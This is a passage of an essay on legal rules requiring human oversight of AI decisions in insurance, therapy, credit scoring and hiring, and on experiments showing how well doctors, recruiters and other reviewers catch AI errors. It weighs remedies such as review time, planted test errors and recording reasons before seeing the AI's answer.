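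The law sets no minimum time for a review. An insurer could have AI summarise each patient's history and recommend a refusal, then give a clinician one minute to read the summary. It is debatable whether she would then have reviewed the history, especially if the software had left out a decisive fact. A regulator could investigate by comparing the number of refusals with the hours that clinicians worked, as the reporters did with Cigna. Article 13 has no penalties, but under these rules the regulator can fine a health plan, and a wilful violation can be a crime.

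SB 1120 covers only decisions about medical necessity. An insurer that rejected a claim because of a wrong code might argue that the law did not apply. Cigna described PxDx in a similar way, as a tool for matching codes. Federal law also largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

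Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but need the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. It may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

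The Illinois law reserves the conversation with the client, as well as the final decision, for the therapist. This suits therapy, where a therapist makes decisions throughout a session, such as whether to ask about a remark or leave it alone. Reserving only the final decision would leave most of the judgement to the software. The rule is also easier to apply than Article 13, because an investigator can establish whether a chatbot talked to a client without measuring anyone's intellectual contribution.

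The Illinois ban may deprive some people of help. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, more than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, and the trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist, so it does not show that software can replace therapists. But many people who want therapy cannot get any, and in Illinois a company could not offer them such a chatbot as therapy, even if clinicians monitored the conversations.

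Whether the law applies also depends heavily on how a company describes its product. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the makers of an app called Ash had closed it to users in Illinois and were urging them to complain to their legislators. The makers objected that the law banned apps like theirs while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but the objection has some merit, because a person in distress can still confide in a general chatbot that nobody designed for the purpose.

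The rule on treatment plans could allow the kind of signature that Cigna's doctors gave, because the Illinois law, unlike California's, does not specify what a review involves. A busy clinic could have software write every plan and a therapist approve dozens in an afternoon. She would still be better able than Cigna's doctors to notice a mistake. Since software may not conduct the sessions, she will normally have talked to the clients and can compare each plan with what they told her.

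## European rules on human oversight and the experiments that test them

Two European Union laws apply to many kinds of work, unlike the rules in Italy, California and Illinois, which were written for particular professions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Both laws rely on human reviewers to catch a machine's mistakes, and researchers have tested how well doctors, recruiters and bank staff do this.

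### The SCHUFA judgment

The German company SCHUFA calculates credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the courts call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not reveal which factors it had used or how much each had counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

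OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who took no action against SCHUFA. She then went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret Article 22. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU treated this right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

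The prohibition has three exceptions. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Safeguards must still protect the person's interests, and they must include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give her view and to contest the decision.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA's score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the final refusal came from a bank, where an employee might have signed it. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused consumers with a low score in almost all cases.

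The CJEU was worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a company could avoid Article 22 by leaving others to act on its scores. The applicant could then get no explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

HeartWise had made much the same argument in Alabama, where the court started from the wording of its licence, whereas the CJEU started from what banks did with the scores. The comparison has limits, because OQ wanted information, not compensation, and the CJEU did not consider whether SCHUFA would have to pay for a wrong score. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the CJEU also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law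 contained a valid exception.

### When a human reviewer makes a difference

The *SCHUFA* judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on an automated result. Suppose an employer's software ranks 500 job applicants, and a manager reads only the top 20 applications and signs rejections for the other 480. Those 480 applicants have a good argument that the ranking was the decision, because it determined who was rejected.

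The test is harder to apply when a person handles every file. One loan officer might study 100 low-scoring applications and refuse 97 of them. A second might refuse the same 97 without opening a file. Their refusal rates are the same, but only the first officer could give her own reasons. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what each officer could see besides the score, how long she spent on each file and what happened when she disagreed with the score.

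Many systems probably remain outside Article 22. In *Humanwashing*, a paper on the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out that the GDPR's right to an explanation depends on a decision being "solely" automated, and they expect most uses of AI to involve some human participation. Companies therefore have a reason to mention a human reviewer without explaining what the reviewer does. *SCHUFA* weakens this incentive where the machine's output nearly always settles the result, but an organisation whose staff occasionally overrule the machine can still say that people decide.

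### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act sets out what a reviewer must be able to do. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

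- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

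The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system may present a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

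Neither article mentions the reviewer's time. "Support" might include it, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 paper on responsibility in medicine, lists time, information and independence among the things a clinician needs to challenge a system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on developers and paying too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A developer could partly make up for the missing time requirement by specifying a minimum review time in its instructions, which the deployer would then have to follow. But few developers are likely to do this, because slow reviews make a product less attractive.

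Enforcement will also be difficult because a regulator can check that a bank appointed and trained a reviewer, but not so easily whether she can recognise a wrong output. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, makes this point in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. He also describes draft European Commission guidelines under which adding a person does not remove a system from the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. The Commission's approach resembles the CJEU's in *SCHUFA* because both depend on what the person can change.

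### The postponement

The oversight duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for hiring, credit scoring and the other uses on the Act's high-risk list. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance.

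The same regulation weakened organisations' duty to ensure that staff using AI understand it well enough. Organisations now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Article 26 will still require competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems. Until it applies, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main general EU rule on decisions that a machine has in effect already made.

### Green's objection

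The American researcher Ben Green questioned this kind of law in 2022, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act. He reviewed policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and found that they assumed, without testing, that people could do the job, while the evidence suggested that they could not. In passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, he argued that such policies "create a loophole" through which agencies can adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Human oversight could therefore do more harm than good by reassuring the public about a system that officials should not have bought.

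Green proposed moving from human to institutional oversight, an alternative that Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) also discuss in *AI and Human Oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. This would shift attention from the employee who signs each decision to the officials who chose the system.

His objection is empirical, and researchers have published a good deal of evidence on it since 2022. The evidence partly supports him, but it also shows that reviewers working with AI can do better than reviewers or AI alone.

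### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Bauer's main evidence is a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians from 20 Chinese hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee scans. Each clinician read the whole set twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The AI showed a diagnosis and a confidence level.

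With AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. The researchers counted 132 of these mistakes (45.5%) as automation bias, because the clinician had read the scan correctly without AI but gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. Bauer cites the figure as proof that reviewers fail in just the way Article 14 anticipates.

That figure is a share of the mistakes, and the 132 cases made up only 1.7% of all readings. The AI also corrected 833 mistakes, about six for each one it caused. The AI alone was right on about 91% of the scans, and clinicians working with it did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone.

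Some of the 132 cases probably reflect ordinary inconsistency. In about 64 readings, clinicians were wrong on their own but right when the AI was wrong, so they cannot have been copying it. If about as many of the changes for the worse would have happened anyway, the AI's wrong answers caused closer to 70 of the 290 mistakes, or just under a quarter. On the scans that the AI misread, clinicians were right 77% of the time without it and 67% with it.

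That is still a real loss, and two details are worrying for the drafters of Article 14. The researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low, but wrong answers with only 25% confidence still misled them. In later interviews, 20 of the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. Telling people about automation bias may therefore do little to prevent it, because they think it affects other people and not them.

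The study was a laboratory exercise about a single diagnosis, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Two of its authors worked for a medical AI company.

### Wrong advice in other experiments

Other researchers have found much larger effects, often by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a separate study that tracked radiologists' eyes while they looked for breast cancer.

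Doctors who use chatbots can be misled as well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors, half of whom received flawed recommendations. A 2024 experiment, described in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, compared two ways of explaining the AI's advice. These were the results:

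| Who took part, and the measure | Without wrong advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms rated correctly (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, same measure (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Radiologists, cancers found (AuntMinnie) | 71% | 39% |
| Doctors trained in AI, diagnostic accuracy (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*) | 84.9% | 73.3% |
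| Doctors shown a local explanation, diagnostic accuracy (Applied Radiology) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Doctors shown a global explanation, diagnostic accuracy (Applied Radiology) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Experience helped the radiologists but did not make them safe reviewers, since fewer than half of the very experienced readers' ratings were correct when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the eye-tracking study, radiologists looked less often and for less time at cancers the AI had missed. One reason for the errors may therefore be that many radiologists never compared their own judgement with the AI's.

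Local explanations, such as a mark on the part of the image that influenced the AI, made doctors trust its advice more quickly whether or not it was right. An earlier study, summarised in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased model. Their accuracy was 61.7% without an explanation and 63.9% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, which is a different skill from judging whether the output is true.

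These percentages are not estimates of how often doctors err in practice. Almost a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual, in which case doctors in practice would do worse. Or they may have relaxed because they knew no patient was at risk, and doctors in practice would do better.

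Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than 100 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The loss was largest in decisions and appeared where the AI was better than the person. Wilson and colleagues suggest that improved models could therefore lead to poorer outcomes, but this doesn't follow, because a doctor with a better AI may make fewer mistakes than before and still make more than the AI would have made alone. The finding is still a problem for laws on human oversight, because it implies that once a system is clearly better than its reviewer, the reviewer's corrections may do more harm than good.

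### Recruiters and bank staff

Doctors in these experiments often trusted the machine too much. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission study, reports a different failure among people who make hiring and lending decisions. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose between candidates using recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. The researchers then interviewed some of the participants and held workshops.

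The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The EU Policy Lab, the Commission unit responsible for the study, reports that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. It concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The unit had earlier said that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024).

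These professionals had the power to override that Article 14 requires, and they used it. But they overrode discriminatory advice no more often than other advice, so their overrides gave little protection. Their high override rate would still have satisfied a regulator that treated such a rate as a sign of healthy oversight.

It may be unfair to expect an individual to notice discrimination. Suppose software recommends 60% of male applicants and 50% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees 20 of each will typically see it recommend 12 men and 10 women, a difference that could easily be chance. The employer, with 2,000 of each, will see it recommend about 1,200 men and 1,000 women, which is very unlikely to be chance. Nobody can detect this kind of error by reading one file carefully. This supports Green's case for institutional oversight, since only the organisation sees enough applications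 to detect the pattern.

### Choice and felt responsibility

A reviewer who can only accept or reject a single recommendation may also stop feeling responsible for it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't blame me* with 274 people recruited online, who supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten videos, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system had blocked none, two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. In the last video every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

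People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another, so a single alternative was apparently enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility.

In the first nine videos, where the AI always left the correct action available, the restriction improved decisions only for the group with one action. The groups with two or four options did not do detectably better than the group with six. The drone was therefore safest when the overseer had nothing left to decide, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require an overseer at all in such cases. They warn that the overseer may become a scapegoat, much like the person in Elish's moral crumple zone.

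Everyone could reject all the actions but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection would not have saved the drone. A radiologist has a better alternative, since she can reject a draft and write her own report. An overseer whose only alternative is to stop the process may have the power Article 14 describes but no sensible opportunity to use it.

The experiment measured feelings of responsibility, but a person can be answerable for a decision without feeling responsible for it. The participants were not professional overseers and had nothing at stake. The experiment also didn't test whether people who feel less responsible check less carefully, which a hospital or bank would most want to know. If two options are enough to make people feel responsible, a company could misuse the experiment's main finding by adding a useless second option to a system that has already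 decided. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and think they should not satisfy the AI Act.

### Two hundred files a day

A reviewer's effect depends on her workload. A city might use AI to assess applications for housing support and employ one person to approve the results. If she has 200 files to review in an eight-hour day, she can spend 2.4 minutes on each, with no breaks. That is much longer than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors averaged, but short for a file with payslips, medical letters and a tenancy agreement.

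If 5% of the outputs are wrong, ten of the day's files contain an error. If she catches a third of these errors, she signs six or seven faulty files a day, or nearly 1,500 in a year of 220 working days. The clinicians in the knee study gave the right answer on about two thirds of the scans that the AI misread, and at that rate she would miss three or four errors a day. At the rate of the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, she would miss eight.

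The rule that two people must confirm a face match has a weakness, because a second reviewer would catch only some of the errors the first missed. If each independently caught a third of the errors, four or five of every ten would still get past both. Their judgments would probably not be independent, because the same plausible output would mislead them both.

Improving the software could do more. If only 1% of its outputs were wrong, there would be two errors a day, and even a reviewer who caught neither would let fewer through than before. But she would see a mistake only about once every four hours, which makes it hard to stay alert. Her review would then do little to protect applicants, though she would still have to answer for both errors.

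### Time and authority

Researchers have proposed many remedies but tested far fewer of them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews generally recommended ways to reduce the bias without assessing whether the methods worked, though some individual experiments have done so.

The most obvious remedy is to give people more time. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on choosing job candidates with AI, found that decision quality depended on how thoroughly people checked the system's output, and thorough checks take time. But an employer that allows more time for each file may find that its staff do not use it. In the knee study, clinicians spent an average of 14 seconds on each scan without AI and 9.4 seconds with it.

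The choice of files to check also matters. If the housing reviewer spent ten minutes on each file, she could check 48 of the 200. A random 48 would contain only two or three of the ten errors, so even perfect checks would let more than seven through, which is worse than skimming everything. If the software could identify the 48 riskiest files, and these contained seven of the errors, careful checks could leave only three uncaught.

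The knee study suggests this may be possible. The researchers identified a range of uncertain AI outputs that covered 16 of the 200 scans but accounted for 55 of the 132 misleading cases. They proposed hiding the AI's answer on those scans so that clinicians would decide alone, and estimated that this would have reduced total mistakes from 290 to 265. The estimate relies on existing readings, so nobody has shown that clinicians would behave this way. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation, found that hiding unreliable answers helps when the person is better than the AI, but that showing every answer works better when the AI is better.

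Authority has less direct evidence behind it. Kandikatla and Radeljić define it as the independence to question and challenge the system's output. The drone experiment suggests that people need a workable alternative to feel that a decision is theirs, but the recruiters and bank staff had alternatives and still did not filter out discriminatory advice. Authority seems to be necessary for good oversight, but it is plainly not sufficient. Even a reviewer with full authority may hesitate to use it if she expects to be treated the way mock jurors treated radiologists who had missed what the AI found.

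### Planted errors and recorded reasons

An employer could also plant known errors among the real files and count how many its reviewers catch. Airport security software already does this by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans. There is little direct evidence that planted errors make people better at overseeing AI, but they are a well-established way to measure oversight. Researchers used essentially the same method when they gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms.

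Checking five planted files would take the housing reviewer only 12 minutes a day and give her employer 100 test cases in 20 working days. If she caught 33, her true detection rate would probably be between 24% and 42%. This rough estimate is enough to show that the city should not describe her review as a reliable safeguard. The test would also give regulators some evidence of the ability that Bauer says they cannot observe.

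Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and they can only include types of mistake that someone has already noticed. Staff may also come to see the test as a trap, especially if managers use the results to punish people whose workload makes careful review impossible. The employer would have to remove every planted file before it affected an applicant or a patient.

Requiring reviewers to record their reasons is the easiest remedy to impose and perhaps the easiest to defeat, because a reviewer can paste the same sentence into every file or ask the AI to write one. The logs that Article 26 requires deployers to keep do not solve this, since they record what the system did but not why a person agreed with it.

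A record made before the AI's answer appears would be harder to fake. The reviewer would write down her own provisional answer, then see the AI's and explain any difference. In the knee study, out of every 200 scans, only the unaided clinician was right on about 14 and only the AI was right on about 21. A second look at those 35 or so scans could in principle have caught mistakes by either, but it would not have caught the mistakes on the four or so scans where both were wrong.

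Having a doctor read every case in full before seeing the AI's answer takes up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. A hospital might accept that for cancer diagnoses but not for routine knee scans. If it did, a doctor whose patient later asked about a missed tumour could explain what she had seen in the image before the AI gave its answer, and why she then changed or kept her view.
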